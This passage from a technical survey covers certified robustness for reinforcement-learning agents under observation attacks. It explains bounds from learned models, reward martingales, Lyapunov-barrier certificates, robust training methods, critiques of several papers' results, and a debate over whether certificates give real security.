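These scores are empirical. The attacks used budgets 13 to 19 times larger than the one in the certificates and lasted many more steps. When Yang and colleagues compared the floor with the return under attack from the same starting state, the gap widened with the horizon. They suggest that the attack may be too weak or that the errors in the bound accumulate. The example of the robot on a line shows that accumulated errors alone can produce a large gap.

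### The assumption about model error

A bound computed in a learned model applies to the real environment only if the model is accurate. Let R̂ be the average worst-case return that CAROL computes, and Var the variance of the individual results. Yang and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean return under the worst attack is at least

R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − [1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ] · C.

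The middle term allows for sampling error. At 95% confidence and with the 25 starting states used in the experiments, it equals 0.89 standard deviations of the sampled results.

The last term accounts for the model being wrong by more than ε_E, which happens with probability at most δ_E at each step. The experiments use δ_E = 0.1. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability that the model stays within its error bound may be as low as 0.35 over 10 steps and 0.12 over 20. The floors that Yang and colleagues report are values of R̂ divided by the horizon, without either correction, so they are not yet complete certificates.

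The constant C can be very large because an early error may grow. If each step can multiply an error in the state by q = 1.5, C contains a factor of about 207 for 10 steps and 13,257 for 20. The printed formula also makes q too small because it leaves out the state's direct effect on the next state. It multiplies the model's sensitivity to its inputs, L_E, by the policy's sensitivity to its observation, L_π. A policy that ignores its observations has L_π = 0, so the formula gives q = 0, but if the environment doubles the state at every step, any earlier error also doubles. The safe value is q = L_E(1 + L_π).

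The error bound is only an estimate. In another version of the paper, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri explain that they would ideally find the model's largest error over all states and actions. Because this is too difficult, they measure the errors in states that random policies visit. A trained agent under attack may reach quite different states.

A more accurate model would only partly help. When Yang and colleagues assumed a perfect model, the floors rose and Walker2d had reasonable guarantees over longer horizons, but the floors still followed much the same trend as episodes got longer. So the larger problem is probably the growth of the boxes and the effect of the attack.

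### Reward martingales: one condition for any length

A reward martingale is a function h that assigns a number to each state and satisfies a condition on single steps, which avoids the need to follow the state through the whole episode. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses such functions to bound the mean return when random noise with a known distribution disturbs the observations, as an inaccurate sensor might. The bound does not cover an attacker who chooses each perturbation.

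For a lower bound, h must satisfy

h(s) ≤ reward at this step + mean of h(next state)

in every state where the episode continues. It must also be at most some number K′ wherever the episode ends. Then

mean return from s₀ ≥ h(s₀) − K′.

This holds because the condition ensures that the reward collected so far plus h at the current state never falls on average. This sum starts at h(s₀) and ends as the return plus a final value of h that is at most K′, so the mean return is at least h(s₀) − K′. Reversing the inequality in the condition gives an upper bound on the mean return.

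Suppose a robot is s metres from its charger and loses one point per step until it arrives. At each step, sensor noise makes it stay in place with probability 0.2, and otherwise it moves one metre closer. The function h(s) = −1.5s satisfies the condition because h rises by 1.2 on average at each step, which more than offsets the lost point. From 10 metres away, this gives a lower bound of −15 on the mean return, whose true value is −12.5. The function h(s) = −s satisfies the reversed condition and gives an upper bound of −10.

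The proof also requires episodes to have a finite average length. Suppose an agent earns nothing and never finishes. If h is 100 in every state it can visit and 0 at the end, the condition holds. Without this requirement, it would guarantee a return of 100, although the agent gets 0. Before they look for h, Zhi and colleagues therefore use an existing method to verify that the system terminates.

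Replacing the mean of h over the noise with its lowest value over all allowed perturbations extends the idea to attackers. If an attacker can shorten each of the robot's steps to no less than half a metre, h(s) = −2s satisfies this stricter condition and guarantees −20 from 10 metres away. Zhi and colleagues do not test this version. It resembles Zhang and colleagues' worst-case calculation for small environments, except that h only has to satisfy an inequality rather than equal the exact value.

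### Training and checking the function

In most tasks, nobody can guess a suitable h, so Zhi and colleagues represent it by a neural network. They train it on a grid of states, with one penalty for violating the condition on single steps and another for violating the limit at the end of an episode. A third penalty favours tight bounds, using returns from simulations as targets. After training, a separate check either accepts the function or finds states that violate the conditions. If it finds such states, the method adds them to the training data, makes the grid finer and trains again.

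The check covers the states between grid points by requiring a safety margin. If every state lies within distance τ of a grid point, the margin is

τ · L_h · (1 + L_f(1 + L_π)),

where L_h, L_f and L_π limit how fast h, the dynamics and the policy can change. With τ = 0.02, L_h = 10 and the other two equal to 1, the margin is 0.6 points per step, which is large in a task where each step earns only one point. A finer grid reduces the margin but takes longer to check.

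The check for lower bounds also replaces the reward at each step with the lowest reward possible anywhere. This makes no difference in Cartpole, where every step earns one point. But in a task with varying rewards, the lower bound cannot exceed the lowest reward times the mean number of steps. One could avoid this by using the actual reward at each grid point, with a margin for how quickly rewards change.

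The margin also relies on the policy's action changing gradually with its observation. Agents for Cartpole and Mountain Car choose between discrete actions, so a tiny change in the observation can switch the action. One way to fix this is to add Gaussian noise to the observation. With σ = 0.1, moving the state by 0.02 changes the probability of any action by at most 8 percentage points, which limits the change in the mean of h.

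Zhi and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, which has four state variables, and on Mountain Car and two other control benchmarks, which have two state variables each. For each starting state, they compared the bounds with 200 simulated episodes. They report that the bounds tightly enclose the simulated returns, but show the gaps only in graphs. In Mountain Car, more noise lowered the return without clearly widening the gap between the bounds.

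Finding and checking a lower bound took 27 to 38 minutes for Cartpole and 11 to 20 minutes for one of the two-variable benchmarks. In a test of the upper bound, the computation exceeded the one-hour limit on all three tasks tested when it started from a coarser grid (τ = 0.04) and refined it more slowly.

They also bound the probability that the return falls far below its mean, but the proof wrongly bounds the deviation over the whole episode by the deviation in the first step. If an agent gains or loses one point at random at each of 100 steps, its return is at least 10 points below the mean in 18% of episodes, although no single step can change it by more than one point. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all the steps gives a valid bound, but the deviations it allows grow with √T.

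### Proving that an agent reaches its target

In some tasks, the agent only has to reach a target without entering a dangerous region. A Lyapunov-barrier certificate proves this with a function V of the state and a level c:

- V is at most c in every starting state.
- V is above c everywhere in the dangerous region.
- From any state outside the target where V is at most c, V falls by at least η in one step.

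Because V keeps falling, the agent can never enter the dangerous region. If V cannot be negative, the agent must reach the target within about V(s₀)/η steps. V is closely related to a reward martingale, since −V/η satisfies the condition for a lower bound on the return when each step gives a reward of −1.

The real environment may not follow the model exactly. Suppose the next state can be up to a distance d from the predicted one, and V changes by at most L_V per unit of distance. V then still falls by at least η − L_V·d, so the guarantee survives as long as

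d < η/L_V.

For the robot on a line, let V be its distance from 0. The target is the region where V is at most 0.2, and the dangerous region is where V exceeds 1. The controller halves the distance at each step, so V falls by at least 0.1 whenever the robot is outside the target. Since L_V = 1, the guarantee holds under any disturbance smaller than 0.1. An observation attack of size ε moves the next position by 0.5ε, so the guarantee also holds under every attack with ε below 0.2, for episodes of any length.

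Work from 2026 on robust neural Lyapunov-barrier certificates trains such functions to tolerate perturbed dynamics and reports certified bounds up to 4.6 times larger than a baseline's on Inverted Pendulum and 2D Docking. Multiplying V by a constant scales η and L_V equally, so improving the bound in the formula above requires V to fall more steeply relative to its sensitivity. The 4.6 ratio is relative to the baseline and does not give the size of the disturbance the controller can withstand. The certificate covers changes to the dynamics, so applying it to an observation attack requires a limit on how far a false observation can move the next state.

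### What the model costs

Reward martingales and Lyapunov-barrier certificates need a description of the dynamics that a verifier can analyse. Engineers can write one for a pendulum, but rarely for a robot in a crowded street. Using a learned model extends the methods to more systems, but the guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. If the model's error provably never exceeds d, a Lyapunov-barrier certificate can treat the error as a disturbance. Yang and colleagues' measurements show only that most errors in a sample are small, which is much weaker than a proven bound.

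The number of state variables also limits these methods. Suppose each variable ranges over one unit and every state must lie within τ = 0.02 of a grid point, measured by adding up the differences in all coordinates. A regular grid then needs about 2,500 points for two variables, about 100 million for four, and more than 10¹⁸ for eight. Zhi and colleagues call this growth the main obstacle to larger systems. CAROL does not need a grid and can handle more variables, but its boxes become too loose after a few steps. Some other shapes would follow the true sets more closely, but Yang and colleagues note that they make training computationally demanding and may not work with gradient-based training at all.

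None of these experiments uses images. A Pong screen has 7,056 pixels, so a grid over all possible screens would be far too large to compute. A certificate could instead track the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, which need only a few variables. It would still have to bound the policy network's output for every altered image of every possible state, and handle the abrupt changes in the dynamics when the ball bounces.

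## Training for larger certificates and what the numbers cover

The size of a certificate depends on the agent as well as the proof. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of certified actions in Pong from 0 to 100% by changing only how the agent trained. Training can also enlarge a certificate by making the agent less responsive to what it sees, so a larger certificate doesn't always mean a better agent.

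### Penalties for the worst case

Zhang and colleagues' penalty for Q-networks pushes the agent to keep its action under attack, even when another action is just as good. RADIAL, the method behind the RadialRL agents that did best in CROP's Freeway tests, takes into account how much a wrong action would cost. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use interval bound propagation to find the lowest value that the chosen action a could have under attack and the highest value that a rival b could have. The penalty for b is

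d · max(0, highest value of b − lowest value of a + d/2),

where d is the amount by which the network prefers a to b without an attack. The term d/2 demands a safety margin between the two actions.

The two Pong situations from the beginning show the effect, assuming that an attack can shift every value by up to 0.3.

| Situation | Values of the two actions | d | Overlap, including the margin | Penalty |
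|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball about to arrive | 0.90 and 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| Ball flying away | 0.81 and 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.595 | 0.006 |

The idle frame has the larger overlap, but its penalty is about 30 times smaller. The smaller penalty makes sense if the goal is a high return under attack, but it helps less with the all-steps condition, which also requires a certificate at idle frames. Oikarinen and colleagues report that their agents withstand perturbations up to five times stronger than earlier methods could handle, and train 2 to 10 times more efficiently than Zhang and colleagues' agents.

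They also propose a test called Greedy Worst-Case Reward. At each step, it finds all the actions that an attacker might cause and takes the one the network rates lowest. This requires only one episode instead of a tree of trajectories, but it gives an estimate of the worst-case return rather than a guaranteed lower bound. Suppose one action leads to a safe 8 points and another leads to 10 points that a later attack can take away. The test picks the first action and gives a result of 8, although an attacker can reduce the return to 0.

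Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the common name "certified defense" for this kind of training because it provides no certificates on unseen data. Each new state still requires computing a certificate.

For policies that choose actions at random, Zhang and colleagues penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities with and without an attack. The total variation distance D between these probabilities is at most √(KL/2). With γ = 0.99, their bound on the lost value is vacuous unless D stays below 0.01. A KL divergence below 0.0002 in every state would ensure this, but the penalty only lowers the average over sampled states.

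### Training with noise

An agent that relies on added noise for its certificate has to play well despite that noise. *Breaking the Barrier* added noise to the images given to trained agents in Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner, and found that they lost most of their reward even without an attack. The paper's own method, S-DQN, puts a denoising network in front of a trained Q-network and trains only the denoiser. The denoiser learns to restore the clean image and to produce images from which the Q-network estimates the right values.

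The scores below are averages over the three games, scaled so that an ordinary agent scores 1 without an attack. The attack could change each pixel by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels.

| Agent | Score without an attack | Score under a gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with noise added afterwards | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| RADIAL, with noise added afterwards | 0.31 | 0.24 |
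| S-DQN based on the ordinary agent | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| S-DQN based on RADIAL | 0.93 | 0.74 |

*Breaking the Barrier* describes the agents with added noise as the earlier state of the art, citing both CROP and policy smoothing. This is unfair to policy smoothing, because Kumar and colleagues trained their agents on noisy observations. The low scores show how agents perform under noise they never trained with.

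S-DQN also counts votes over noisy copies, as randomized smoothing does for images, instead of averaging Q-values. This removes the need to know the range of the Q-values and helps at idle frames. Suppose "up" beats "stay" by 0.81 to 0.80 on 90% of the noisy copies. The averages are too close for CROP to certify with 10,000 samples, but the vote is 90 to 10, which gives a radius of 0.64 for σ = 0.5.

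For continuous actions, the same paper's S-PPO takes the median action over the noisy copies. (PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps.) Under an attack of size ε, each coordinate of the median action stays between percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the unattacked actions. If ε is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. The range is narrow only if the agent acts almost the same on most noisy copies.

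The paper's finding about attacks is at least as important as its new agents. Wu and colleagues had tested smoothed agents with a standard gradient attack, which ignores the noise. The new attack adds random noise to the image before computing the gradient, so it searches among images like those the network will receive. Both attacks can change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Game | S-DQN without an attack | Standard attack | Attack that includes the noise |
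|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

The Freeway agent would have seemed almost immune if tested with the standard attack alone. High scores in earlier tests of smoothed agents may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to robust agents. For S-PPO, including the noise in the attack made no significant difference.

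*Breaking the Barrier* also reports higher certified lower bounds on the return for its agents than for agents that had noise added only after training. These bounds apply to much smaller attacks than those in the tables. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by 0.05 gives an attack with an l2 size of 4.2, which grows to 42 over 100 frames. Keeping B/σ at 1 would then require noise with a standard deviation 42 times the difference between black and white.

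### Training for caution

Li and colleagues, who extended ReCePS to risk-averse users, also tested whether risk-averse training raises the certified lower bound. They trained agents with different values of β, where a more negative value means more caution, and certified each agent for both risk-neutral and risk-averse users.

Under the earlier formula for normally distributed returns, the certified mean is μ − sB/σ, where μ is the mean return and s is the standard deviation. Caution usually lowers μ somewhat but also lowers s, so it could raise the certified mean. The following agents are invented.

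| Agent | Mean | Standard deviation | Floor for B = σ | Floor for B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Cautious | 97 | 5 | 92 | 87 |
| Very cautious | 85 | 3 | 82 | 79 |

Moderate caution helps here, especially against larger budgets, but the very cautious agent loses more reward than it protects. Li and colleagues found this pattern in all three of their tasks. In Lunar Lander, the lower bounds on the mean return rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. The results for Cartpole were similar.

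Their third task makes the reason easier to see. A machine wears out over ten levels, and the agent decides at each step whether to repair it. A repair costs 2, or 5 if the machine has reached the last level. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers this threshold. According to Li and colleagues, an agent that repairs early is more likely to make the same decision when it misreads the wear. With too much caution, it pays for repairs that the machine doesn't need yet. (Their printed formula for wear stops at the second-to-last level, so a machine that nobody repairs would never cost anything. The experiments presumably used a corrected version.)

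The error in the l2 threshold does not explain the rise and fall, because the printed formula is correct for σ = 0.5, the noise level in the machine task, and the pattern also appears for l1 attacks, where the threshold is correct. A more serious concern is that ReCePS-style algorithms may take the lowest possible return from the sampled episodes. Cautious agents have fewer disasters, so their samples are more likely to contain none, which would make their floors too high. Any such error is largest at large budgets, where the reported benefit of caution is also largest. Each curve also shows a single policy, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the drop at −0.8.

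### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually to make it cheaper to run. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, prove that it can never worsen a certain bound on the value lost to an attack:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ C · c · L · ε.

C is the constant from Zhang and colleagues' theorem, and c depends on how much randomness the policy adds to its actions. L is an upper limit on how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. Pedley and colleagues compute a limit for each layer from the sizes of its weights, then multiply these limits together to get L. Setting a weight to zero can't increase any layer's limit, so it can't increase L.

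The theorem assumes a feedforward network whose activation functions have a limited slope. The policy must either add Gaussian noise of fixed size to its actions or turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The weights that remain after pruning must also stay unchanged, because further training can increase them and raise L again.

Pedley and colleagues' theorem shows that pruning never makes the bound worse, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that pruning never makes a policy less robust. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input x, and the output is 3x − 3x. The output is always 0, so no attack can change it. Pruning the second weight makes the output 3x, which an attack can change, even though L falls from 6 to 4.2.

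The bound limits the difference between the returns with and without an attack, not the return under attack. A fully pruned network has a difference of zero because it ignores its observations. Pedley and colleagues account for this in another theorem, which adds a term for the reward lost through pruning.

Their experiments use γ = 0.99 and action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bound is then vacuous unless L · ε is below about 0.0025. For the Hopper robot, they use a budget of ε = 0.075, so L would have to be below 0.034, and a policy that meets this limit hardly reacts to its observations.

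The experiments measure returns under four known attacks, although the paper describes the gains as certified robustness. For each robot, the table shows the pruning level that had the best average score across runs with and without an attack. Pruning removed the smallest weights. A score of 1 matches the score of an unpruned agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty.

| Robot | Weights removed | Score without an attack | Average score under attack |
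|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

These averages over five training runs are encouraging, but choosing the best level after seeing the scores inflates them. In 7 of the 12 combinations of robot and pruning method, the weakest run scored below the unpruned baseline, in one case at 0.22. Pruning may often help, but neither the theorem nor the experiments show that it can't hurt.

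### A certificate for a policy that nobody uses

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trains four agents to navigate an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. Each agent sees a 5 × 5 window around itself, and all four use the same policy. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 steps. The tests cover 21 combinations of disturbance type (attack or sensor noise) and strength.

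One method attacks the agents during training and penalises changes in their action probabilities. A second fine-tunes the policy this produces, adding a term that rewards a larger certified radius. For comparison, Ahmed also applied this term after training to recorded trajectories, instead of letting the agents keep playing.

| Training | Success without an attack | Average success under attack | Success in the worst test | Average certified radius |
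|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| With attacks and penalties | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| The same, then fine-tuned for the radius during play | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| The same, then trained for the radius on recorded trajectories | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

The policy with the largest certified radius did worst under attack. Ahmed used σ = 0.10 and 500 noisy copies per state, which caps the radius at 0.22. The policy's radius averaged 0.207, so in most states it chose the same action on nearly every noisy copy. An agent that always waits would reach the cap. Ahmed attributes the policy's poor performance to states that never appeared in the recorded trajectories, where it had learned nothing useful.

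The certified radii apply to a smoothed version of each policy, which takes a majority vote over the actions chosen for noisy copies of the observation. Smoothing at σ = 0.10 reduced every policy's success rate without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed deploys the policies without smoothing. The best deployed policy did better in its worst test than its smoothed version did with no attack. But the deployed policy has no certificate, because the most common action over the noisy copies can differ from the action on the clean observation. Ahmed acknowledges this and uses the radius only to compare how smoothly the policies respond.

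Even for the smoothed policy, the certificate covers only weak attacks. An observation consists of 75 numbers, and an attack that changes each by 0.2 has an l2 size of 1.73, about twelve times the best policy's average radius of 0.141.

The attack results are also inconclusive. A single gradient step with a budget of 0.20 reduced the ordinary policy's success rate to 2.5%, while ten smaller steps with the same budget, repeated from five random starting points, left it at 72.5%. A longer search should be better at changing the agents' actions, but a changed action does not always make the team fail. An attack aimed directly at the success rate might damage the defended policies much more than either of these, and the policies' certificates could not rule that out.

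### Attacks outside the budget

Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker can avoid a certificate by using a different norm. On an 84 × 84 image, an l2 radius of 0.5 guarantees protection only up to 1.5 grey levels per pixel if the attacker may change every pixel. Other attacks look small but are large in every norm. For example, moving a white ball of 2 × 2 pixels by two pixels on a black background changes eight pixels completely, which has an l2 size of 2.8. CARRL could handle this attack because it checked every possible shift, but a norm-based certificate for Pong would have far too small a radius to cover it.

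Training against one kind of attack can make an agent less robust to other kinds. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested three kinds of agents on image changes chosen without reference to any particular policy: ordinary agents, RADIAL agents and agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. The ordinary agents were more robust to these changes than the other two.

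The experiments on certified returns use games, simulated robots and control problems, not language-model agents. A perturbation budget for text would need a different measure, such as the number of edits, which Cullen and colleagues mention for sequence classifiers.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Someone who hears that a model has a guarantee may neglect other protections, although the guarantee covers only one kind of attack up to a certain size. They also warn that attackers can use certificates to learn where an attack cannot succeed, and advise giving only trusted users access to them. A Pong attacker who knew the certified radius at every frame could save its budget for the frames with the smallest radii.

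They accept the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but they expect the word "guarantee" to mislead people, particularly those without technical training.

Li and colleagues see certificates as a way to interrupt the cycle in which each new defence lasts only until someone finds a better attack. If a return certificate is valid and covers the deployed policy, no future attack within its perturbation budget can push the return below the certified minimum. This holds even if the attacker knows the certificate, because the proof already accounts for the most damaging perturbations that budget allows. Such a certificate rules out surprises like the attack that cut S-DQN's Freeway score from 34.0 to 6.6, when a standard attack had barely lowered it.

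An attacker can exceed the budget or use a different kind of attack, so the guarantee is most useful when something outside the agent enforces the limit. For example, if a robot stops whenever two independent position sensors differ by more than 10 centimetres, an attacker who controls only one sensor cannot shift its reading much further than that without stopping the robot. An attacker who controls a camera's entire image faces no comparable limit, so a certificate for small pixel changes guarantees little against that attacker.
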